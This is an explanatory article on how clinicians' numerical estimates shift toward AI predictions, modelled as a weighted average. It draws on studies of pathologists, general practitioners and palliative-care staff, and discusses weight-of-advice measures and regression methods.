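# Anchoring on AI predictions in medicine: modelling a clinician's final estimate as a weighted average

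## Anchoring, advice and the three numbers in an AI-aided estimate

Anchoring on an AI prediction is the tendency of a clinician's estimate to shift toward an AI system's estimate of the same quantity. Researchers study it in numerical estimates, such as a patient's risk of cancer or the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. The clinician's final estimate usually falls between the one they would have made alone and the AI's. Researchers describe it as a weighted average of those two values and treat the weight on the AI's estimate as the strength of the anchoring.

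For example, a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue under a microscope) working alone might estimate that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. If she instead sees the software's estimate of 40% before she decides, she might write 29%.

Her independent estimate, made without seeing the AI prediction, is 20%. The AI prediction is 40%, and her AI-aided estimate is 29%. The tissue did not change between her two estimates, so one would naturally attribute the nine-point increase to the AI. The case is invented, but its proportions are close to those in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts judged the same images first without an AI and then with one.

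### Why nine points can matter

Tumour cell percentage is the share of cells in a sample that are tumour cells. Counting them would be more accurate, but it takes too long for daily work, so pathologists estimate by eye. Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues (2019), in *Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology*, drew up recommendations with ten experienced pathologists from ten European countries. They stress that the estimate should reflect the number of cell nuclei, not the area the cells cover. This is hard to judge by eye because tumour cells are large and noticeable, while lymphocytes, which are small immune cells, are easy to miss even though each holds about as much DNA as a tumour cell.

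The next laboratory tests the sample's DNA. Many cancer drugs work only against tumours with a particular mutation, and a sequencing test looks for that mutation in a mixture of tumour cells and ordinary ones. Suppose every tumour cell carries the mutation on one of its two copies of a gene. If 20% of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, only one gene copy in ten has the mutation. As that percentage falls further, the mutation becomes indistinguishable from the test's background noise. Each method therefore needs a minimum percentage of tumour cells, and Rosbach and colleagues use 25% for direct DNA sequencing.

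The pathologist's 20% is below that threshold and her 29% is above it. At 20%, the laboratory would look for tissue with a higher proportion of tumour cells. If it found none, Dufraing and colleagues recommend adding a written warning to any negative result that the test may have missed a mutation. At 29%, the laboratory would test the sample and add no warning. If the tissue really holds 20% tumour cells, the test can then miss a mutation, and the oncologist may choose a treatment based on a false negative.

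But the software may have been right. If the true share is 40%, the pathologist alone would have rejected a usable sample, and *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* gives an unnecessary second biopsy as the likely consequence. Rosbach and colleagues regard underestimation as generally the less severe error. A move from 60% to 69% would matter much less either way, since both figures are far above the minimum.

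Pathologists' unaided estimates can be inaccurate enough that an AI could improve them. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), nine pathologists judged 47 slides of lung tumours, choosing among eleven categories, most of them ten percentage points wide. A manual count served as the correct answer. The lowest and highest estimates for the same slide were on average 6.3 categories apart, more than half the scale. A third of the estimates missed the count by at least three categories. With 20% tumour cells as the minimum for testing, the pathologists passed samples that fell below it in 27 of 72 readings, or 38%. A sensible pathologist who receives an AI prediction for this task therefore has reason to doubt her own estimate.

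### The wheel of fortune

The word "anchoring" comes from a setting where the number shown was irrelevant to the question. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched the spin of a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

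The wheel's two stops were 55 points apart and the two median answers were 20 points apart, so a bit more than a third of the difference between the stops showed up in the answers. None of it should have, because the wheel gave no information about the United Nations.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the value in front of them and adjust, but typically stop adjusting too soon. People can also produce the starting value themselves. The same article describes two groups of high school students who had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in rising order. The first few steps give a larger figure when the multiplication starts from 8, and the median estimates were 2,250 for the falling order and 512 for the rising order. Both groups had apparently computed a little, extrapolated, and stopped far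 short of the correct answer, 40,320. Similarly, the pathologist's own first impression of 20% could act as an anchor and keep her from adjusting far enough toward a better number on the screen.

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value on a later estimate. It is a bias only to the extent that the pull exceeds what the value's information justifies. The wheel's number carries no information about the answer, so any pull from it is bias. An AI prediction justifies some pull, because a program that has located and classified the cells in an image provides some information about the answer, even if it is imperfect. Collins (2025) bases his objection to the label on this difference in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* How much weight such a prediction deserves depends on its accuracy.

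### Advice and the judge-advisor design

Psychologists study the influence of informative numbers in a separate line of research, which uses the judge-advisor system, an experimental design that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The participant, called the judge, gives a first estimate, receives an estimate from an advisor, and then gives a final estimate. With the pathologist as the judge and the AI system as the advisor, these three estimates are 20, 40 and 29.

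In the advice experiment, each judge gives her own estimate before seeing the advice, so researchers can calculate how far one person moved on one case. They need that distance to work out how much weight she gave the advice. Tversky and Kahneman did not ask their participants for an estimate without the wheel, so their experiment shows the anchor's effect only as a difference between two groups of people.

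*Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) reports four experiments that presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. Participants gave the anchor less weight, but it still shifted their final judgments systematically. How much they used the information was related to how confident they felt when it was advice, but not when it was an anchor. To Hütter and Fiedler, this suggests that people did not regard the anchor as informative even though it influenced them. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a human or a computer.

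In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt used the judge-advisor design and told participants that the advice was useless. Participants still moved their estimates toward it, and some of this shift remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice. The remaining shift was no smaller for bad advice than for good.

Together, these experiments make it hard to attribute the pathologist's nine-point move to a single cause. Some of it may come from a reasonable belief that the software counts cells better than she does. Some may come from merely seeing a 40 on the screen, and she would have made that part of the move even if the 40 had come from a wheel. We can't tell from her three numbers how much each contributed, because they are the same in either case.

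### Where automation bias comes in

Nearly all the medical literature on this subject also uses the term "automation bias", which means following an automated system's output instead of checking it, including when the output is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That definition covers both omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a system's wrong instruction.

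Anchoring and automation bias can each occur without the other. The wheel experiment showed anchoring with no automated system involved. A radiologist who misses a fracture because the software marked nothing has made an omission error, which is automation bias, but had no number to anchor on. Even when there is a number, a clinician who types in the AI's 40% without looking at the slide has made no adjustment at all, so her estimate isn't a case of insufficient adjustment from an anchor. Collins makes a similar point about experiments with yes-or-no decisions, where people who agree with an AI may have started from its answer and adjusted too little, or may have simply deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to.

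Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, note that earlier work treated anchoring on an AI as part of automation bias and attributed it to blind trust in machines. They attribute it instead to the effort of adjusting away from a starting value, since people tend to stop once they reach an answer that seems plausible. This explanation suggests a different remedy, because more time for the decision might help a person who adjusts too little, whatever she thinks of the machine.

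The distinction is less clear in practice, partly because saving effort also contributes to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, which gives some support to the effort explanation, and when they viewed AI more favourably, which looks like the trust explanation.

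The other reason for the overlap is that a single answer can show both anchoring and automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues call anchoring a facet of automation bias, particularly where people fail to move far enough from a faulty output or abandon a judgment that was right. If the true share in the example is 20%, the pathologist moved toward the AI and crossed to the wrong side of the 25% line. This is a negative consultation, a case in which a correct independent judgment becomes wrong after incorrect AI advice, and Rosbach and colleagues count such cases to measure automation bias. Suppose instead that the truth and all three estimates were ten points lower, with the line still at 25%. The truth is 10%, she would have said 10%, the AI shows 30%, and she writes 19%. She has moved just as far toward the AI, so the anchoring is the same, but this measure of automation bias doesn't count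 the case because her answer stays on the correct side of the line.

### Stable in people, or not

One way to test whether two effects are the same is to compare how they behave when measured in individuals. A measure is reliable if it gives much the same result for the same person each time. Suppose each participant answers forty questions, and a researcher computes one susceptibility score from the odd-numbered questions and another from the even-numbered ones. If people with high scores on one half also have high scores on the other, the score measures something about them. If the two halves are unrelated, the score is mostly noise, even when the effect is clear in the group as a whole.

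Rebholz, Röseler and Groß (2025) made this comparison in *Assimilation to External Cues*, using open data from three published experiments with 344 participants in total. They found high reliability for advice taking, none for anchoring, and intermediate reliability for hindsight bias, in which people who have learned the right answer remember their earlier guess as closer to it than it was.

The anchoring result fits what others have found. Röseler (2024) collected a large set of anchoring scores for a meta-analysis and concluded that most tasks measure individual susceptibility with very low reliability. For the few more reliable tasks, it was doubtful whether the scores measured anchoring at all. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* reports an experiment that scored the same people in four common ways. The anchors shifted people's estimates, but all four scores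 had very low or zero reliability. The article raises doubt about whether people differ in their susceptibility to anchoring at all.

The comparison with advice taking is less secure than the anchoring result alone. The three data sets differed in how informative the outside value was, in the subject of the questions and in how the researchers computed the scores. Rebholz and colleagues judge that these differences cannot fully explain the gap, and they planned a new experiment to hold them constant. A later preprint of *Assimilation to External Cues* includes that experiment but reports a simulated result in place of a real one, so the comparison has still not been tested on equal terms.

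Even a well-established gap in reliability between advice taking and anchoring would not prove that they work by separate mechanisms. Seeing a number may shift everyone's estimate by roughly the same amount, while people differ in how much they trust an advisor over themselves. Advice taking would then combine anchoring with a stable personal tendency, and only differences in that tendency would make the measure reliable. This explanation would fit the finding by Schultze and colleagues that useless advice still influences estimates, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

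It does make using one name for both look like a mistake. A clinician who sees an AI prediction is in the same position as the judge with an advisor. If the comparison holds, she probably gives the AI a fairly consistent weight, and it makes sense to ask whether experienced clinicians give it less weight than beginners do. The same question about the wheel could not be answered reliably with the scores now available. Calling both effects "anchoring" also implies that any movement toward the AI's prediction is an error. That was true of movement toward the wheel's number in the 1974 experiment, because the wheel's number carried no information about the answer. Some of the pathologist's nine-point movement may be an error too, but calling it anchoring doesn't establish how much.

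## The weighted-average formula and the weights measured in clinicians

The pathologist in the example moved nine points toward an AI prediction that was twenty points from her independent estimate. She covered 45% of the distance, and that fraction is the weight on the AI. If I stands for the independent estimate, A for the AI prediction and F for the final, AI-aided estimate, then

F = (1 − w)I + wA

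where w is the weight. With her numbers, 0.55 × 20 plus 0.45 × 40 comes to 29.

After an experiment, researchers know I, A and F and want to find w. Subtracting I from both sides leaves F − I = w(A − I), so

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

When psychologists compute this ratio for one case, they call it the weight of advice. Harvey and Fischer introduced it in 1997, in experiments where people used a map to estimate the number of infected cattle in Britain and then saw an estimate supposedly made by someone else.

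As long as I and A differ, the right value of w will make the formula fit any answer the clinician gives in a single case, even one she picked at random. The formula becomes a claim about behaviour only if we also assume that clinicians give the AI roughly the same weight from case to case.

### When the ratio leaves the range from 0 to 1

Suppose a clinician's independent estimate is 40 and the AI prediction is 60. If her AI-aided estimate is 50, the ratio is 10/20, or 0.5. If it is 65, she has gone past the AI prediction, and the ratio is 25/20, or 1.25. If it is 35, she has moved away from the AI prediction, and the ratio is −5/20, or −0.25.

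A share of 125% or −25% makes little sense, and the reason for such an answer is often unclear. Rosbach and colleagues read a negative share as a sign of distrust, but the clinician could also have looked at the image again and happened to arrive at a lower number.

The ratio is unstable when the gap between the clinician's independent estimate and the AI's prediction is small. Say her independent estimate is 58, the AI predicts 60, and her final estimate is 55. A change of three points is trivial for an estimate made by eye, but it gives a ratio of −1.5. If she had rounded up to 60 instead, the ratio would have been 1. Each extra point in her final estimate changes the ratio by 0.5 when the gap is two points, compared with 0.05 when the gap is 20. A single case like this can distort an average. If nine other cases each have a ratio of 0.5, including this one lowers the mean to 0.3.

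When I and A are equal, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. No other formula could recover the weight, because a weighted average of 60 and 60 is 60 whatever the weights are. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, had to exclude 215 of their 3,140 responses (about 7%) for this reason. Some researchers also exclude near-ties. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment whose analysts dropped every case in which I and A differed by less than five units.

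### Clipping and the normalised reliance index

Researchers usually clip values outside the range, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. The earlier 1.25 becomes 1, and both −0.25 and −1.5 become 0. A clinician who moved away from the AI's prediction then gets the same weight, 0, as one who ignored it.

Clipping also shifts averages. If a clinician ignores the AI but her answers vary slightly, half her ratios might be 0.25 and half −0.25, for a mean of 0. Clipping changes the negative ratios to 0 and raises her mean to 0.125, so she appears to follow the AI a little. If a clinician always adopts the AI prediction, apart from the same variation, half her ratios are 0.75 and half are 1.25. Clipping reduces the 1.25s to 1 and lowers her mean from 1 to 0.875.

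Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, warn that clipping negative weights to zero prevents the average from ever being negative, which favours the conclusion that people take advice. Rosbach and colleagues are concerned that clipping pulls the mean toward the centre and may hide how strong the anchoring is. Both concerns are right, and which effect is larger depends on whether people mostly ignore the advice or mostly adopt it.

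Clipping does little damage when few values fall outside the range. Pálfi and colleagues clipped 106 responses, about 3%. Only nine of their responses moved away from the algorithm's prediction, so nearly all the clipped ones must have gone past it. Their participants saw their first answers again before giving the second, which limits random variation between the two. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists gave their two estimates two weeks apart, so more of those pairs probably produced values outside the range.

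Rosbach and colleagues instead used the normalised reliance index, which Lee and colleagues had used in 2022:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The vertical bars turn each difference into a distance without a direction. The index is the distance between the clinician's two answers divided by the sum of that distance and the distance between her final answer and the AI prediction. If her final answer lies between I and A, the two distances in the denominator add up to the whole gap between I and A, so the index equals the weight of advice. Outside that interval, the two measures differ.

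| I | A | F | Weight of advice | After clipping | Normalised reliance index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 65 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 60 | 35 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 58 | 60 | 55 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 60 | 55 | undefined | undefined | 0.5 |

The index always stays within the range, but it doesn't show the direction of the shift. The clinician who moved from 40 down to 35 scores 0.17, as would one who moved up from 40 to about 43. If she had dropped from 40 to 0 after seeing an AI prediction of 60, she would score 0.4, which looks like fairly ordinary reliance on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't show direction or detect overshooting.

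In the last row of the table, the AI prediction matches the clinician's first answer exactly, and she changes her answer anyway. The index is then 0.5 whatever she changes it to, because her final answer is equally far from the AI prediction and from her first answer. Rosbach and colleagues excluded only the cases in which all three numbers were identical, so any case of this kind would enter their average as a reliance of 0.5.

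### General practitioners and a cancer calculator

Pálfi and colleagues applied the weight of advice to a judgment that general practitioners (GPs) make in ordinary practice. The 157 GPs in the study each read descriptions of 20 invented patients whose symptoms might point to bowel cancer. For each one, they estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have the disease. They saw ten patients in each of two sessions, held at least a day apart.

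The GPs then saw the same description again, this time with an estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator that British GPs can have in their practice software. They also saw their own first answer and could revise it. Those who wanted to keep it had to type it in again, so that keeping it would not be easier than changing it. QCancer's estimates ranged from under 1% to 57%, and half of them were below about 4%.

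The GPs' independent estimates were on average 16.5 percentage points away from QCancer's. After seeing its estimate, they moved 10.2 points toward it and ended up 6.4 points away. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.59, and the median was 0.60.

About half the GPs, chosen at random, had first read a description of the calculator. They read that its developers had used the records of 2.5 million patients and that, in a validation study, it distinguished patients with cancer from other patients about 90% of the time. Reading this made no detectable difference to how far the GPs moved their estimates. Most of them already had a good opinion of such tools, so the description may have added little.

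The weight of 0.54 may be too high or too low for everyday practice. The GPs volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms, so they may have been unusually open to them. They also knew that the researchers could compare their first answers with the calculator's, which may have encouraged them to move towards it. On the other hand, a GP seeing patients doesn't write down an estimate before looking at the screen. Pálfi and colleagues expect that without a first answer of their own, GPs would end up closer to the algorithm, and they judge that their design more likely understated the algorithm's influence than overstated it.

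### The same advice under two labels

In the GP study every participant knew the advice came from an algorithm, so the study can't show whether they would have changed their estimates as much on a colleague's advice. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, tested this with 283 doctors, nurses and other clinicians in palliative care. Each participant read five summaries based on real patients with advanced cancer and estimated the probability that each patient would survive the next two weeks. They then saw another estimate and gave their final one.

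That other estimate always came from PiPS-B14, an algorithm that predicts survival. The researchers told half the participants this. In the other half, they told doctors that the estimate came from a nurse and everyone else that it came from a doctor. The mean weight was 0.44 when clinicians believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they believed it came from a colleague. Bruun and colleagues reported a difference of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.18).

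Both groups saw the same numbers, so better advice can't explain the difference. The word "algorithm" may not fully explain it either, because the algorithm group also read that PiPS-B14 had matched the accuracy of doctors' and nurses' predictions in an earlier study. The other group read no such statement about their supposed colleague, so some of the extra weight may be a response to that reassurance, even though equal accuracy is no reason to prefer the algorithm to a doctor or nurse.

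Both groups can be compared with participants in decades of experiments on other kinds of advice. In Harvey and Fischer's cattle experiments, the weight on advice was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, and Bailey and colleagues quote about 30% as typical in this research. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own estimate egocentric discounting. The palliative-care clinicians who thought the advice came from a colleague gave it a similar weight, 0.31.

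Bailey and colleagues' own pooled mean weight is somewhat higher, at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), based on 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

The weight participants gave to advice depended on how the advisor was described. It was 32% when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The clinicians had just read that PiPS-B14 was as accurate as a professional, so its weight of 0.44 is unsurprising.

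The GPs' weight of 0.54 is higher than all of these averages, and Pálfi and colleagues call it one of the highest in the literature. But it is close to another result of the meta-analysis. When the description of the advisor was neutral, people moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with one correct answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as a stock forecast. Estimating the risk of cancer from a few lines of text is more like the second kind of question. The palliative-care clinicians' task is too, though, and they gave the algorithm less weight. Neither comparison shows whether a weight of about half is right.

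### A mean that may describe nobody

The mean weight was 0.54, which is slightly more than halfway from the GP's first answer to the calculator's estimate, but only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. GPs kept their first answer in 29.0% of responses and adopted the calculator's estimate outright in 27.2%. The remaining 44% were compromises, many of them close to the calculator's estimate.

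The same mean weight can lead to different outcomes when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose two groups of pathologists both have a mean weight of 0.5. In the first, everyone moves halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. In the second, half the pathologists keep their own estimate and half adopt the AI's. As before, the sample needs at least 25% tumour cells. The true share is 20%, the pathologists' independent estimates are also 20%, and the AI wrongly shows 40%. Everyone in the first group writes 30% and passes a sample that should fail. In the second group, only the half who adopt the AI's 40% pass it.

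In a second example, the truth and the independent estimates are 10% and the AI prediction is 30%. The pathologists who go halfway write 20%, and none of them makes the wrong decision. In the other group, the half who adopt the AI prediction write 30% and wrongly pass the sample. The mean weight is 0.5 for both groups in both examples. Yet the share of wrong decisions among the pathologists who go halfway is 100% in the first example and 0% in the second, while in the other group it is 50% in both. The mean weight alone therefore isn't enough to predict how often a faulty AI will cause an error.

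*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) presents a dual hurdle model, which divides the response to advice into two steps. First, the person declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, and the model estimates a probability for each. Second, a person who compromises chooses a weight between 0 and 1, and a statistical distribution describes how these weights spread around their average. Each step has its own regression, so a factor such as the distance between the advice and the person's initial estimate can affect the first choice, the size of the compromise, or both.

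In such a model, the mean weight is the probability of adopting plus the probability of compromising times the average weight in a compromise. People who decline add nothing. For the GPs, this gives 0.54 = 0.272 + 0.438 × 0.61, so those who compromised went about 61% of the way on average. A campaign could raise the mean by persuading GPs to move further when they compromised, or by persuading a few more of them to stop ignoring the calculator. A rise in the mean weight alone wouldn't show which behaviour had changed.

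Himmelstein and Budescu applied their model to earlier experiments in which people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from other people. The preference came from the first step, where both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright. Those who compromised did not move further toward an algorithm's advice than toward a person's. Something similar could explain the gap between 0.44 and 0.31 in the palliative-care trial. Bruun and colleagues repeated their analysis with the weights sorted into five bands and still found the difference. However, the lowest band, which covers everything below 0.2, combines clinicians who kept their answer with those who moved it slightly, and the top band combines those who adopted the advice with those who moved at least 80% of the way to it.

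The GPs' pattern isn't universal. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis that Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented in 2026, applied a dual hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people adopted the advice outright fairly rarely. The studies differed a great deal, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised. The GPs adopted the advice outright 27.2% of the time, while Pálfi and colleagues note that people in earlier studies typically did so less than 10% of the time. They think the reason may be that the GPs' advice came from an algorithm built on evidence, while the earlier advice came from other people.

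*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) compared people who revised their own estimate after advice with people who combined two other people's estimates. Both groups had the same feedback about past accuracy. Participants often ignored the advice when one of the estimates was their own, but averaged when neither was, so an inability to average doesn't explain why people keep their own answers. Having made the first estimate seems to matter, but Soll and Mannes found that neither of the two leading explanations, that people have better access to their own reasons and that they have a flattering view of themselves, adequately accounted for the effect.

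The percentages from the GP study count responses, so they do not show whether individual GPs consistently keep their own estimate, adopt the calculator's or compromise between the two. A GP who kept one answer may have adopted the calculator's estimate for the next patient. Himmelstein and Budescu did find substantial differences between individuals in how often they choose one estimate and how often they average.

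### Advice that is near and advice that is far

How far the advice is from the clinician's own view varies from patient to patient. Early experiments suggested that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own estimate. One explanation, from research on attitudes, is that people reject a message that is too far from what they already believe. In an earlier interview study, experienced GPs likewise said they ignored an algorithm when it conflicted with their judgment. If they do, a cancer calculator is useless in the cases where it could correct a serious mistake.

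Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, examined this in six experiments. In the first, 27 students estimated 60 air distances between European capitals and then received advice. A computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by between 5% and 75%, which let the researchers control how far the advice was from the estimate. The students believed it came from a skilled earlier participant.

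The weight was low when the advice was very close to the student's own estimate, rose steeply as the advice got farther from it, and then slowly declined. Students ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat a small difference as no difference and see no need to adjust. The second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, showed the same pattern.

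People can give distant advice less weight and still move further towards it. Suppose someone goes 50% of the way to advice that is 20 points from their own estimate, and 40% of the way to advice that is 50 points from it. The weight has fallen, but the shift has doubled from 10 points to 20. In the students' answers, the shift kept growing as the advice became more distant. This contradicts the theory that people reject whatever is far from their own view, which predicts that the shift will eventually shrink.

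The GPs' answers also fit the students' pattern. Pálfi and colleagues fitted a curve to the size of each GP's shift. The curve climbs by 0.78 points for each extra point of distance at a distance of zero, and by nearly 0.6 at a distance of 50 points. It never turned down within the range of the data, so these GPs did move toward the calculator's estimate even when it was far from their own, regardless of what experienced GPs say in interviews.

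Advice close to a person's own estimate can have an effect even when its weight is zero. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the distance people move toward advice as a continuous measure of their trust in the advisor. This measure fails when the advisor agrees with them. The students in the first experiment became more confident after near advice although they rarely changed their answers, and the gain disappeared once the advice was some 35% to 40% away. A GP who estimates 5%, sees a calculator's 6% and keeps her estimate has a weight of 0, but she may well trust the calculator and feel reassured by it. If doctors have low weights because an AI mostly confirms what they already think, their hospital could wrongly conclude that they distrust it.

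Distance also affects the average that a study reports. The GPs moved 10.2 points across an average gap of 16.5, or 62% of the way, but their mean weight was 0.54. The mean weight counts every response equally, so a GP who ignores a two-point gap lowers it as much as one who ignores a forty-point gap, while the 62% depends mostly on the large gaps. The 62% is higher because the GPs tended to give the calculator less weight when the gap was small, as the students did with near advice.

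A regression estimates one weight from all the cases together, and it also gives cases with large gaps more influence. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the regression weight is 0.55 for advice from both a personal AI and a human expert. In the same experiment, the mean weight of advice is 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert, after clipping and removing cases with small gaps. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes regression weights as an alternative to ratios computed case by case. Rosbach and colleagues used this approach with their pathologists.

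## The pathologist experiment and its regression model

Rosbach and colleagues' experiment can show how following the AI affected people's accuracy, because its images have a correct answer. Annotators had already marked the individual cells, and at least one expert pathologist had reviewed the marks. The GP study used invented patients, who have no true risk of cancer, so it could measure how far doctors moved toward a calculator's estimate but not whether they ended up closer to the truth.

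Participants estimated the tumour cell percentage in the same 20 images twice, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction for each image. Of the 31 people who finished the first round, 28 also finished the second, which gave 560 pairs of estimates. These 28 were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of pathology staff. Fifteen of them had more than 15 years of experience.

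The images came from three public collections, two of breast cancer and one of colorectal cancer. The researchers deliberately included difficult images, with dead tissue, uneven staining, many immune cells or very few tumour cells.

In each round, participants judged ten of the images, with a ten-second countdown for each. The researchers had first estimated from a standard model of mouse and keyboard actions that seven seconds would be enough to enter an answer. Pilot testers found that too short, so the researchers chose ten seconds, the fastest tester's average time. The image and the AI's output blurred after three quarters of the time. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended, so there were no missing estimates.

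### What the AI showed

The researchers generated the AI predictions with a working neural network trained on one of the breast cancer collections. The network located the cells in an image and classified each as a tumour cell or another kind. The AI prediction was the percentage of tumour cells calculated from these detections. The detections were highly accurate on about half the images. On the others, the network made many errors, which the researchers attribute to differences between the collections.

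Participants saw the predicted percentage next to the image, along with the cells the network had most confidently classified as tumour and non-tumour. These two samples, called prototypes, were meant to explain how the network classified cells. A slider also let participants cover the image with coloured dots, rust red for tumour cells and teal for the rest.

The dots are a better check on the prediction than the prototypes. If the network had misclassified a cluster of lymphocytes as tumour cells, a participant could see red dots on them, and an area of missed cells would have no dots. The prototypes show only the network's two most confident classifications, so they could look convincing even when its count was badly wrong.

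The experiment led to three papers, so they are not separate confirmations. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) examined how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) examined whether participants favoured predictions that agreed with their own errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) contains the regression for all 560 pairs.

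### The regression, term by term

With I for the independent estimate, A for the AI prediction and F for the AI-aided estimate, the regression is

F = b₀ + b₁I + b₂A + u + e

The coefficient b₂ is the weight on the AI prediction. Suppose a participant gave the same independent estimate for two images, but the AI prediction was ten points higher for one. If b₂ is 0.44, the regression predicts that the AI-aided estimate will be 4.4 points higher for that image. Similarly, b₁ is the predicted change in the AI-aided estimate for each one-point increase in the independent estimate, with the AI prediction held constant.

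The intercept, b₀, is a fixed number of points added to every prediction the regression makes. It would be positive if participants' second-round answers were higher than the sum of the two weighted values. The last term, e, is the error, which is the difference between an individual answer and the sum of the other terms.

The remaining term, u, is a personal baseline, and it makes this a linear mixed-effects model. Each participant supplied 20 of the 560 pairs. *Mixed-Effects Models in R* (Fox and Weisberg, 2015) explains that one can't reasonably assume observations from the same cluster are independent, and repeated measurements of one person form such a cluster. If one pathologist's AI-aided estimates are always three points higher than the weights predict, all 20 of her answers reflect the same habit. The model gives her a baseline of about +3, so it doesn't count that habit as 20 separate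 pieces of evidence. "Mixed" refers to the combination of fixed effects, which are the same for everyone, and random effects such as u, which vary from person to person around an average of zero.

The baseline shifts all of a participant's predicted answers by the same amount, but it does not give her a weight of her own. A pathologist who always adopts the AI prediction and one who always ignores it get the same b₂, even if that value describes neither of them.

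The model also has no baseline for each image, although the estimates cluster by image. If an image seems to contain more tumour cells than it does, all 28 participants may overestimate it. They all saw the same AI prediction for each image, so the 560 pairs contain at most 20 different AI predictions. The reported p-values below 0.001 therefore probably overstate the precision of the estimated weight on the AI.

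### Why not average the ratios

In the earlier example of ten cases, one case with a gap of only two points had a ratio of −1.5, which lowered the mean weight of advice from 0.5 to 0.3.

A simple regression shows how to avoid this. Suppose the two weights must add up to 1 and there is no intercept or personal baseline. Then F − I = w(A − I) + e, and the usual method of least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, gives

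w = Σ(A − I)(F − I) / Σ(A − I)²

where Σ means adding up over all cases. If r is the ratio for one case, then F − I is r(A − I), and the formula becomes

w = Σ(A − I)²r / Σ(A − I)²

This is still an average of the ratios, but each ratio's weight is now the square of its gap. If the nine ordinary cases have gaps of 20 points, each has a weight of 400, while the case with the two-point gap has a weight of 4. The average is then 0.498 instead of 0.3. A case in which I and A are equal has a weight of zero, so nobody has to exclude it to avoid dividing by zero.

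The disadvantage is that large disagreements have the most influence on the regression weight. A gap of 40 points counts four times as much as a gap of 20. If clinicians treat distant predictions differently from near ones, the weight mostly describes how they treat the distant ones.

Rebholz and colleagues also object to the ratio on conceptual grounds, because it mixes the final judgment with the independent estimate and the advice that the person bases it on. A regression separates them, with the final judgment as the outcome and the estimate and advice as predictors. It also has an error term, so a clinician's answer can vary a little without each variation counting as a change in how much she relies on the advice.

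The separation helps when there is more than one adviser. Suppose a pathologist sees an AI prediction, then hears a colleague's estimate, and then answers. To calculate a ratio for each, a researcher would have to ask her for another answer in between or assume that she gave both the same weight, a restriction Rebholz (2023) describes in his dissertation. A regression can include both pieces of advice and estimate a weight for each from the final answers.

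### A model in which the weight itself varies

Rebholz and colleagues' own model differs from the one fitted to the pathologists. It has two levels:

F = (1 − w)I + wA + e

w = b + s + t

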